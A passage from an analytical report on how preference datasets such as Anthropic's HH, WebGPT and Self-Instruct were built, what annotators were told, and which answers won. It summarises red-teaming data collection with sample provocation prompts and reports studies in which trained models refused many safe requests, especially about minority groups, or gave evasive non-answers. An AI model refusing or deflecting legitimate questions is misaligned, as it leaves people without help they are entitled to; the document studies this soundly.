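A conversation typically yields about four comparisons, so these 162,000 comparisons come from only about 40,000 conversations. (The public release is slightly larger, at 169,352 pairs.) Each conversation needed a subject, and a small group of workers chose most of them. Early in the project, Anthropic found that roughly 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the data. It checked how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were and kept the workers whose dialogues it liked. Later it used a regular group of around 30 workers, plus a larger pool that mostly did red-teaming.

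These workers had no problem of their own to solve. Mechanical Turk paid them by the task, which Bai and colleagues note rewarded quick conversations, and questions about cooking or history are quick to think up. Their own experiences probably also limited what they asked about. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, none was 55 or older, and 25 reported no disability. Workers are less likely to think of asking about a pension dispute or a missing wheelchair ramp if they have never faced one, though they still can. However, Anthropic discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspect that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

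Anthropic also sent the regular workers ideas to try. For the helpful part, it suggested asking for a text in a different style, asking questions about a Wikipedia article, or asking the model whether it has a family. For red-teaming, it suggested pretending that the model had given tips the day before on how to rob a bank, or asking why machine screws matter when cooking pasta. None of the suggestions is about justice, rights or animals.

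Much of the material about rights in HH probably came from attempts to violate them. The audit's examples of duty, civility and justice all read like red-teaming prompts: one user wants to rob a dentist, another compares Latinos to rats, and a third wants to buy a slave. Obi and colleagues merged the release into one corpus, so their shares don't separate the red-teaming part from the rest. If, in the extreme case, every item about rights came from red-teaming, the 3.12% that the annotators found in the whole corpus would be about 11.5% of the red-teaming part. A dataset with the near-equal split of the first stage would then have had about 5.6%. The share of rights in HH may therefore depend a good deal on when Anthropic stopped collecting red-teaming data, which has nothing to do with how much anyone valued rights.

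### Questions from a forum for explanations

Nakano and colleagues took almost all of the questions for WebGPT from ELI5, a dataset of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The rest came from other existing collections, so the contractors who compared answers did not choose the subjects.

| Source of the question | Comparisons | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
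| ELI5 | 21,068 | 97.8% |
| Requests to fact-check a model's answer to an ELI5 question | 185 | 0.9% |
| ARC, a set of school science questions | 161 | 0.7% |
| TriviaQA, from trivia websites | 134 | 0.6% |

These shares cover all 21,548 comparisons that OpenAI collected. OpenAI released the 19,578 that it considered suitable for training a reward model, and their mix is presumably much the same.

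The forum suited the project because OpenAI wanted a model that could search the web and then write a paragraph-length answer to an open question, with sources that a contractor could check. Some forum posts were not really questions, so Nakano and colleagues put "Explain:" in front of them. A post titled "gravity", for example, became "Explain: gravity". The whole dataset thus consists of requests to explain or establish something, which is largely why the audit's classifier put 78% of it under Wisdom/Knowledge.

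Even questions on moral subjects tend to fall under Wisdom/Knowledge. Nakano and colleagues print a randomly chosen ELI5 question about why society decided that certain words are "bad". The model's answer mentions insults about religion, skin color, ability and gender. An OpenAI contractor, answering the same question, traced two racial slurs back to the racist science of the 1850s and to Columbus's enslavement of Native Americans. Both answers deal with discrimination, but an annotator who could give only one label would probably choose Wisdom/Knowledge because the person wanted an explanation.

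Flagging may also have removed some controversial questions. For most of the project, contractors could skip a comparison by flagging its question as one that made no sense or "should not be answered". The browsing tool had a similar option for nonsensical or controversial questions. Nakano and colleagues removed the contractors' flags near the end because they felt that people were overusing them. Questions about abortion or policing seem like ones people would flag, so the procedure could have made an already scarce kind of question scarcer.

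The reinforcement learning stage brought no new subjects. For it, the team used 90% ELI5 questions and 10% trivia.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

Peng and colleagues made GPT-4-LLM by taking the instructions from Alpaca and having GPT-4 write new answers. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the Alpaca team had generated those instructions with a method called Self-Instruct and taken the original answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Instruct* (2022) as a cheap alternative to having people write instructions. They used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions for about $600.

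Self-Instruct starts from a pool of 175 seed tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote with their labmates at the University of Washington. At each step, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The language model continues the list from "Task 9:", adding at most seven new tasks. A filter throws out any new instruction whose wording is too close to one already in the pool. The others join the pool, where they can serve as examples in later prompts. The model also writes the answers to the tasks.

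A language model given a list of tasks tends to add similar ones. After eight tasks about emails, recipes and sorting numbers, it is likely to write a ninth of the same sort and unlikely to write a question about the rights of migrant workers. Wang and colleagues found that coding tasks in the prompt make further coding tasks more likely, and they conclude that the seed tasks used in prompts should be as diverse as possible.

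A short calculation shows how much the seeds matter. If $k$ of the 175 seeds are of some type, and the program draws six of them at random, the chance that a prompt contains at least one of that type is

$$1 - \binom{175-k}{6} \Big/ \binom{175}{6}$$

With one seed task about rights, 3.4% of prompts would include it. With five, 16% of prompts would include at least one, and with fifty, 87% would. With none, a task about rights can appear only if the model generates one without having seen an example. The program may then draw that task for one of the two places in a later prompt that are reserved for generated tasks, but it will eventually be choosing from tens of thousands of them.

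There is some evidence against this. Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with the most similar seed using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Many of the new instructions overlapped little with any seed. This rules out simple copying, but it is weaker evidence that the types of task are new. "Turn down a job offer by email" and "Write a note declining a wedding invitation" are the same kind of request but have almost no words in common. The filter uses the same score, with a cutoff of 0.7, so a repeated type of task can pass if it is worded differently.

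The seeds did include some social questions. One of the method's prompt templates contains seed tasks that ask the model to detect hate speech in a Reddit thread, find the toxic phrase in a text, identify biases, and spot a stereotype and explain it. All of these tasks involve classifying or marking up prejudice in a text. A model that imitates good answers to them learns to label hate speech, which is quite different from knowing how to advise the person it was aimed at.

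The language model also skews the questions. Wang and colleagues expect the method to help most with tasks that are common in the model's pretraining text, and warn that it may be brittle with unusual instructions. *Orca* (2023), a paper on training smaller models with GPT-4's explanations, lists limited task diversity and simple queries among the main weaknesses of Alpaca and similar projects.

Improving a dataset's answers does not fill gaps in its questions. Wang and colleagues had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite all the answers in their dataset, and the model they trained on the result did 10% better with human judges. Peng and colleagues did much the same to Alpaca with GPT-4. A stronger model may mention the welfare of hens when asked about eggs, but rewriting answers can't add a missing question about asylum. Adding such questions requires changing how the instructions are generated.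 *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* proposes a variant of Self-Instruct in which the model receives a topic and a type of instruction, then writes a matching instruction. Anyone who controls the list of topics can add asylum or animal testing to it.

### Underrepresented relative to what?

All three datasets fall far short on rights by the simplest standard, an equal share for each category. This shortfall can't show that a dataset is defective, because the equal share of 14.3% depends only on the number of categories. If Obi and colleagues had counted human rights and animal rights separately, the equal share for the two together would have been 25%. If they had merged the two information categories, the equal share for information would have dropped from 28.6% to 16.7%.

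It is more natural to compare the datasets with what people actually ask. OpenAI and Anthropic built them before ChatGPT existed, when there was little use to measure, but there is now much better evidence. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together make up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression are both fairly small. The study covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025 and used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of conversations. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample contained 1.5 million conversations and the service had 700 million weekly users.

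The 80% measures something different from the similar figure for HH, where information-utility values account for about two thirds of the items. Chatterji and colleagues sorted conversations by topic, and a topic can involve almost any value. The tenant's letter about the wheelchair ramp would presumably count as writing, and a request for help with a panic attack might well count as practical guidance. The 80% could therefore include quite a lot of empathy and some justice.

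Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measures emotional support more directly. In 2.9% of conversations, which it calls "affective", the user came with an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, counseling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The sample was 4,459,238 randomly drawn conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude between 6 and 18 April 2025, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025). A small Claude model classified the conversations. On 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, its labels for conversation type matched those of human raters 84% of the time.

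Annotators put 6.1% of HH's items under Empathy and 5.9% under Well-being, so HH has no obvious shortage of either compared with what people bring to Claude. The comparison is rough because the audit's categories are wider. They include a user who wants to lose ten pounds, whereas Anthropic removed requests for written content and required a personal exchange. Anthropic also had to separate emotional conversations from information-seeking ones, a distinction that gave the Purdue team trouble. In a separate check on about 116,000 conversations, 14% of those that seemed emotionally significant fell outside Anthropic's categories. Many were requests for medical information, which Anthropic deliberately excluded as information-seeking. Under both schemes, a question about what a biopsy result means could count as information-seeking even if the person asking is terrified.

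The dominance of information in HH mostly reflects what people ask chatbots for. It is unclear whether the same holds for justice and rights, because neither the 2.9% figure nor the three largest ChatGPT topics show how often people ask about them. WebGPT matches real use least well, because users often ask for drafts and edits, and its questions almost never include such requests.

Observed use is also an unreliable standard, because it depends partly on the product. Anthropic attributes the low figure for romantic and sexual roleplay (under 0.1%) to Claude's training, which discourages it, and warns that platforms built for companionship or therapy may see very different use. People who get a stiff answer about their grief probably don't bring it up again. A developer who copies the observed mix into the next dataset would mistake an effect of earlier training for a fact about what people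 want.

A need's share of conversations also understates how many people have it. If someone has 50 conversations a year with an assistant, and each has a 2.9% chance of being affective, the chance that at least one is affective is $1 - 0.971^{50}$, or about 77%. In reality, affective conversations will cluster among certain people, so the true share of people who have one in a year is lower, but it could still be far above 2.9%.

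Developers who build for one profession need to know whether the data cover the situations its members will meet. In a hospital, these include an adult who refuses a transfusion, a teenager who wants to keep a prescription from her parents, and a man with dementia whose children disagree about surgery. A percentage doesn't measure this coverage, since a thousand near-copies of the transfusion case would leave the other two uncovered. WebGPT, with about eight items on rights, would surely fail such a test, but nobody designed it for hospitals, and it would do no better as a guide to drug doses. Developers who used it in a hospital without adding other data would be at fault for the gaps.

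The strongest reason to call the imbalance a defect comes from what is at stake when a rare question does arise. A poor answer about the history of cheese does little damage, whereas a poor answer to someone facing deportation can do a great deal. A toy model makes the trade-off explicit. Let $f_i$ be the share of users' questions that belong to type $i$, $h_i$ the harm that a bad answer does, and $n_i$ the number of training examples of that type. Suppose that the rate of bad answers is $a/n_i$, so that it halves when the examples double. The expected harm per question is

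$$\sum_i f_i\, h_i\, \frac{a}{n_i}$$

One more example of type $i$ reduces this by about $f_i h_i a / n_i^2$. The best division of a fixed number of examples makes that gain equal for all types, so $n_i$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{f_i h_i}$. If 3% of questions are about rights and everything else counts as one type, the division is as follows.

| Harm of a bad answer about rights, compared with other questions | Best share of examples about rights |
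| --- | --- |
| The same | 15% |
| 10 times as great | 36% |
| 100 times as great | 64% |

Even if the stakes were equal, the rare type's share of the dataset should be five times its share of everyday use, because the first examples of each type help the most. The exact numbers are unreliable because they rest on an invented learning curve and assume that examples about cheese teach a model nothing about deportation. In fact, some of what it learns about careful, honest answers will carry over. In preference data, extra pairs also help only if the two answers differ in how they handle the relevant right. But as long as extra examples bring diminishing returns and little carries over, a dataset that copies everyday use will contain too few of the rare and serious questions.

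Anthropic's HH dataset already overrepresents one kind of serious question relative to everyday use. Hardly any users want help with a bank robbery, but 27% of the comparisons come from people who were trying to provoke harmful responses. This makes sense if one bad answer can do a lot of damage. The same reasoning would justify paying workers to play a tenant, an asylum seeker or a patient who refuses treatment, but Bai and colleagues did not ask workers to do this in the instructions or suggestions they published.

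## What annotators and AI judges were told to prefer

If a preference dataset includes a question about rights, an annotator or AI judge must choose the better of two answers. Paid annotators chose for HH and the WebGPT comparisons, and GPT-4 chose for the comparison data that accompanied GPT-4-LLM. The annotator criteria printed in the HH and WebGPT papers cover honesty and sources at length, empathy and courtesy briefly, and rights and animals not at all.

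### Two tasks for the HH workers

In the helpful part of HH, Bai and colleagues gave workers a fairly full description of a good answer. Workers had to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses and consider whether each was a thoughtful, reasonable attempt to help or to find out what the user needed. The assistant should help the way a friend or an expert would, be polite and friendly, decline highly inappropriate requests, and never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior. On important or sensitive questions, it should be humbler than usual and encourage the user to seek expert advice.

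If a user describes a difficult personal situation, helping "might involve showing empathy and understanding", but a user who asks for something practical just wants a concise answer. In one example, a user with a cat and a new dog asks how to introduce them. Anthropic marks down a reply that calls the pets cute and asks for more detail, because it is friendly but doesn't begin to help. By this standard, the tenant who asks how to word a letter about a wheelchair ramp has made a practical request, so a worker who followed the instructions would probably prefer a reply that simply gave a draft to one that opened with sympathy.

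Much of the guidance warns against falsehoods, such as invented statistics and websites, or an assistant's claim to have a son who is good with animals. Anthropic told workers to treat web links with great suspicion, but they often preferred answers with links that did not work.

The red-teaming part came with much less guidance. Workers tried to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things and picked the more harmful of two answers, but Bai and colleagues largely let them decide what "harmful" meant. In a later message, Anthropic suggested that its regular workers ask for important information and treat factual errors in the answer as harmful. The rejected answer in a red-teaming pair may therefore be the crueler one or just the less accurate one.

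Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

### What WebGPT's contractors rated

OpenAI's contractors had a much longer procedure, which took about ten minutes per comparison. Nakano and colleagues describe it step by step. The contractor read an answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were, and marked each claim for how well the sources supported it and how relevant it was to the question. After doing the same for the other answer, the contractor compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and then gave an overall rating. (Most of these steps were optional 90% of the time.) Only the overall rating went into training. For that rating, OpenAI encouraged contractors to use their judgment but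 to consider five things, roughly in this order:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it offers additional helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains

This list is sensible for a system that answers factual questions, but it makes moral judgments hard to rate. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or it was common knowledge. If someone asks why supermarket eggs are so cheap, an answer can easily cite a source for the size of a battery cage. If it adds that keeping hens this way is wrong, the contractor has to decide whether that claim is common knowledge, unsupported or irrelevant, and the last two count against the answer. The list probably favors facts about rights and welfare, such as what a law forbids, over judgments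 about them.

None of the five criteria rewards an answer for challenging a question's premise. Nakano and colleagues noticed that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question and seems to be influenced by its stance. They warn that this could reinforce what users already believe.

A separate group of contractors used much shorter instructions to compare WebGPT's answers with the top-voted answers from Reddit. They rated accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, so these instructions did not mention a prosocial value either.

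### AI judges

For the comparison data released with GPT-4-LLM, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from three models, both to evaluate models and to train reward models. No annotators were involved, so the ratings reflect what GPT-4 treats as a good answer, which depends on how OpenAI trained it. A reward model trained on these ratings will tend to inherit GPT-4's preferences among values.

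A developer who uses an AI judge can write values into its prompt. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for judging whether an answer is harmful. The judge must consider whether the answer is "offensive or discriminatory", aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without modesty or care. Another prompt in the paper is for predicting which answer to a Reddit question would get more upvotes. It includes the guidance that people often upvote answers that are helpful, relevant, interesting or entertaining.

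| Judge and task | Main criterion | Prosocial or rights-based value named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH workers, helpful part | More helpful and honest | Empathy (for personal problems), politeness |
| HH workers, red-teaming part | More harmful | Civility, through the word "offensive" |
| WebGPT contractors | More useful overall, with unsupported claims weighing most | None |
| AI judge, harmlessness prompt | Harmful or not | Non-discrimination, civility, care with advice |
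| AI judge, Reddit prompt | More upvotes | None |

Only the AI judge's harmlessness prompt names a rights-based value. HH workers could count discrimination as harmful, and many surely did, but their criterion did not distinguish it from swearing.

### Who the annotators were

Anthropic recruited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk and freelancers on Upwork. The regular group of about 30 came from the two platforms in roughly equal numbers, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of that group's comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. It vetted the regular workers by reading their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter anyone by how well their choices matched other people's.

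Both groups answered a demographic survey. In the larger pool, which mostly did red-teaming, 94 of 115 respondents (82%) were white, as were 19 of 28 (68%) in the regular group. Across both groups, 11 of the 143 respondents were Black, six were Asian and two were Hispanic. The published results do not cover religion, politics or income, so readers cannot tell whether any of the people who judged remarks about Muslims were Muslim.

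For WebGPT, 10 contractors from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data and 46 from Surge AI provided the rest, though the top five contractors provided about half of all the data. OpenAI paid them by the hour after a paid trial. Nakano and colleagues describe them as generally highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree, but give no figures on age, gender or ethnicity, and their survey of the contractors asked about job satisfaction rather than background.

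On about 320 HH comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and its workers made the same choice about 63% of the time. Two people who agreed on a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest would match about as often. Agreement was higher at OpenAI, where researchers agreed with their contractors 74% of the time and the contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspect that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample of their data. But if many choices are close to random, even a shared preference for one value will show up only faintly.

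### The audit from McGill and Mila

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) at McGill University and the Quebec AI institute Mila also studied HH in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Unlike the Purdue team, they kept the dataset's two parts separate and read the chosen answers to judge their quality.

The helpful part makes up about 73% of the data, and its conversations are longer on average. Words like "oregano" and "squash" are frequent in it, and its topics include cooking, history and holidays. The red-teaming part contains many slurs and words about crime, and its topics include digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. In a topic model, the two parts shared only one topic, made up of words about the interaction itself, such as "human" and "assistant".

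Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms from earlier research and found that these are also unevenly distributed. "Old", "young" and "American" are overrepresented in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming part. When a model is trained on both parts, the mentions of Muslims and Jews in its training data therefore come disproportionately from conversations where someone is trying to provoke harm.

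The team also sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters. Nine cover racist language, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, harmful pranks, violence, theft, drugs and other illegal activities. The tenth contains irrelevant prompts, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while other prompts concerned bestiality and violent crime. The dataset gives every pair equal weight and does not mark how serious each one is.

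To see what kinds of answers workers had chosen as less harmful, the team read 400 conversations and drew up three categories. They then labelled a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen red-teaming conversations by hand. They checked only whether the chosen answer dealt acceptably with the attack, and didn't question the workers' ideas of harm.

| Category of chosen answer | What the model does | Share of 4,200 |
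| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats the question, doesn't understand it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

So nearly nine in ten of these preferred answers are ones a developer would not want a model to imitate. The harmful answers were preferred only because the alternative was worse. With 4,200 conversations, chance should shift these shares by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty, because the researchers labelled each conversation only once and couldn't measure how often they would disagree. The line between "unhelpful" and "acceptable" also seems hard to draw. A model that responds to a racist remark by asking what the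 user means may have misunderstood the remark or learned to deflect.

### Training on the data

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on HH. These models were small and dated even in 2024. The team chose older models so that they could attribute any safety behavior to HH, since newer ones might already have had extensive safety training.

They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without any prompt that contained one of the 50 identity terms. Each model was first trained to imitate the chosen answers for one round, then trained with DPO for two rounds. If the red-teaming part is 27% of the data, about 12% of all the answers the model imitated were harmful, another 12% were non-answers, and only about 3% were acceptable answers to a red-teaming prompt.

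The team tested the models with XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal exaggerated safety behavior, such as refusing a safe request because it contains the word "killing". A good model answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones. For each prompt, the team generated 25 answers of up to 50 tokens and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Each cell of the table gives the refusal rate for safe prompts, followed by the rate for unsafe ones.

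| Model | Helpful part only | Full HH | HH without identity terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The red-teaming data clearly taught the models to refuse requests, including many safe ones. "Sorry" appears in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Counting this word probably overstates the gain in safety, because some of these answers apologize for not understanding the question and the method counts them as refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from the many non-answers among the chosen responses.

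To compare groups, the researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into each of the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Only the identity term varied, so it caused the difference. The model was therefore least likely to answer reasonable questions about discrimination when they concerned some of the groups that face it most often.

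Refusal rates were generally lower for groups that appear more often in the helpful part. Removing the prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost all the terms tested, which supports the view that the models had learned to associate certain groups with harm. However, this also removed some of the examples that teach refusal, and refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three models. Removing the same number of randomly chosen prompts from each part, as a comparison, would have shown how much of the drop was due to the identity terms.

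It's unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Bai and colleagues used models with 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. But earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's own models also gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of prompts from the helpful part of the dataset in reinforcement learning.

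### How a non-answer wins

These findings matter for rights because much of the material on rights in HH probably entered through red-teaming prompts. Suppose the user who wants to buy a slave gets two answers, one suggesting where to look and the other saying "I'm not sure what you mean". The worker picks the first as more harmful, so the second becomes the chosen answer. That's the right choice between the two, but it teaches the model to be vague about slavery. The model can learn to prefer an explanation of why slavery is wrong only if the data include pairs that contrast such an explanation with a vague reply.

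The hand labels allow a rough estimate of the number of such pairs. Suppose that each answer to a red-teaming prompt is harmful with probability $h$, a non-answer with probability $f$ and acceptable with probability $g$, independently of the other answer in the pair, and that workers always choose a harmless answer over a harmful one. The chosen answer is then harmful only if both are, so $h^2 = 0.437$ and $h \approx 0.66$. If workers choose evenly between non-answers and acceptable answers, the other shares give $f \approx 0.27$ and $g \approx 0.07$.

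| Pair | Probability | Pairs out of 42,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A non-answer and a harmful answer | $2hf \approx 0.35$ | about 14,900 |
| An acceptable answer and a harmful answer | $2hg \approx 0.09$ | about 3,900 |
| An acceptable answer and a non-answer | $2fg \approx 0.04$ | about 1,600 |

On these assumptions, pairs that reward a non-answer over a harmful one are about nine times as common as pairs that could teach a model to prefer an acceptable answer to a non-answer. Even the 1,600 may be too high, because a worker who has to say which of two harmless answers is more harmful will often have only a faint preference, and Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. All these figures are rough, because the two answers in a real pair respond to the same prompt and so are not independent.

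Bai and colleagues identified much the same problem. They write that a model can probably score well on red-teaming prompts just by learning which requests are harmful and saying something like "I can't answer that". They wanted it to behave like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. Their procedure made this very hard to learn, because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so the data rarely showed a sophisticated response to a harmful request after the first turn. They recommend that other developers have workers choose the better answer instead. This would need clearer instructions, because workers in early versions of the task sometimes found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful answer.

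Some of their printed samples show this kind of avoidance. For each prompt, the team generated 17 answers and showed the one its reward model ranked in the middle. Asked how to get rid of homeless people, the model replied, "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question." Asked whether one skin color is better, it said it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion. Google's LaMDA had answered the same question by saying that skin color has nothing to do with being better or worse. But Anthropic's model sometimes took a position, firmly rejecting the idea that people with mental illness are crazy and arguing against a user who suggested that developed nations should "civilize" the others.

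Other researchers often treat the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as unavoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues read 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Bai and colleagues, and found that half mention the trade-off as a necessary result of making models safe, rather than a result of poor data or oversimplified goals. Fewer than half of the 100 papers are about safety, and many use HH mainly as a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences.

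### Should Anthropic have defined harm?

Bai and colleagues give several reasons for leaving harm undefined. They wanted to test a training method, not to prescribe how an assistant should behave. They think human feedback is most useful where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to put into rules. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They also say that researchers alone should not decide what behavior to expect from deployed AI systems. They suggest, as one possibility, that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality preference dataset with input from a wider range of people.

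Chehbouni and colleagues reply that the vagueness causes problems later. The dataset puts privacy leaks, advice on crime and hostility to Muslims under one label, though each needs different expertise and a different remedy. Mistakenly refusing requests that contain the word "killing" is annoying at worst, but mistakenly refusing requests about certain groups can worsen existing inequalities. The researchers recommend addressing each kind of harm separately, in its social context, and linking it to harm in real life.

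The reply's point about the prompts is convincing. Even a short list of harms would have discouraged questions about alphabet soup, and a severity label would have let developers give serious cases more weight. The appeal to the crowd is also weaker than it seems, because the crowd was mostly white and Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its regular workers as they came up.

But a definition would have done little to improve the poor quality of the chosen answers. Workers could choose only between two answers, so if both were harmful, they had to prefer a harmful one, however carefully Anthropic had defined the term. Better candidate answers would have helped more. In the final stage of the project, Anthropic let its Upwork workers edit an answer and stored the edited version as the preferred one, but that stage collected no red-teaming data. Naming a value in the criterion also doesn't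 ensure that answers reason about it. "I'm not sure what you mean" is neither offensive nor discriminatory, so it would pass the AI judge's harmlessness test as easily as an explanation of why nobody may own another person.

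## Which features of an answer win comparisons

Instructions only partly determine which answers annotators prefer, as the HH workers showed by favoring answers with broken links. Learning what a dataset rewards therefore requires comparing its chosen answers with its rejected ones. The Purdue totals are too coarse for this, because they are almost identical for chosen and rejected answers.

Movva and colleagues look for how paired answers differ and test which differences are associated with winning. In SEAL, Revel and colleagues label the answers in HH for features chosen in advance and measure how a reward model scores each feature.

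### Finding features without a list

The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* starts with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 1,536, that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Movva and colleagues compute embeddings for both answers in a comparison and subtract one from the other, which removes much of what the answers share, such as their topic.

The result is still 1,536 numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A sparse autoencoder turns them into something shorter. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a fixed set of building blocks, using only a few of them for any one input. With $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the two embeddings, it finds an approximation of roughly this form:

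$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is one of 32 features, and $z_j$ is the amount of that feature in a given pair. On average, only four of the 32 amounts are nonzero. A positive $z_j$ means that answer A shows the feature more, and a negative value means that answer B does. The researchers train a separate autoencoder for each dataset without using the annotators' choices, so the features describe the dataset's measurable preferences.

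Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Given only this description, GPT-5-mini marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers drop the feature unless these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation is 0.33, so the descriptions fit their features only loosely. Movva and colleagues advise people to read the underlying pairs as well.

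The annotators' choices come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Without this term, any feature typical of long answers would get credit for their length, which annotators often reward. To make the effects easier to interpret, the researchers express each one as the predicted win rate of an answer when it shows the feature more than its rival, minus its predicted win rate when the rival shows it more. If an effect is −34 points, the answer that shows the feature more wins about 33% of the time and its rival about 67%.

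All these effects are correlations. Each regression includes only one feature and length, so the estimated effect of a feature can reflect another feature that tends to accompany it.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. HH is the only one that the Purdue team also audited. The others include PRISM, Community Alignment, votes from LMArena (a website where visitors compare two models' answers), and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes.

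The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might decide those comparisons and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore provide little evidence of how annotators weigh accuracy, even though requests for information make up most of HH.

To see how much the features miss, the team compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

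| Dataset | AUC of the features | AUC of the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

HH has by far the weakest fit, probably in part because the method uses only the answers and ignores the prompts. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to someone planning a bank robbery and a bad one to someone asking about a new dog. HH contains both kinds of request, so its effects are averages over two tasks in which opposite features sometimes win. Letting embeddings of the prompt and the answer interact raised the AUC of an embedding-based predictor on HH from 0.647 to 0.674. This gives the explanation some support, but most of the gap between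 the predictor and the reward model remains.

Other checks went better. Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their preferences in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Three outside machine learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices, and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

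### Which values won and lost

The full lists have 16 to 31 features per dataset. Most concern format, directness and detail, but some relate to values. Where the original feature describes the absence of something ("doesn't emphasize community"), the table reverses both the wording and the sign.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
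| HH | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH | Expresses emotions or moral judgments | +5 | 11% |
| HH | Deflects or expresses uncertainty | −14 | 23% |
| HH | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Offers general emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 | 11% |
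| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Explains at length, with ethical reasoning, instead of replying minimally | −2 | 7% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
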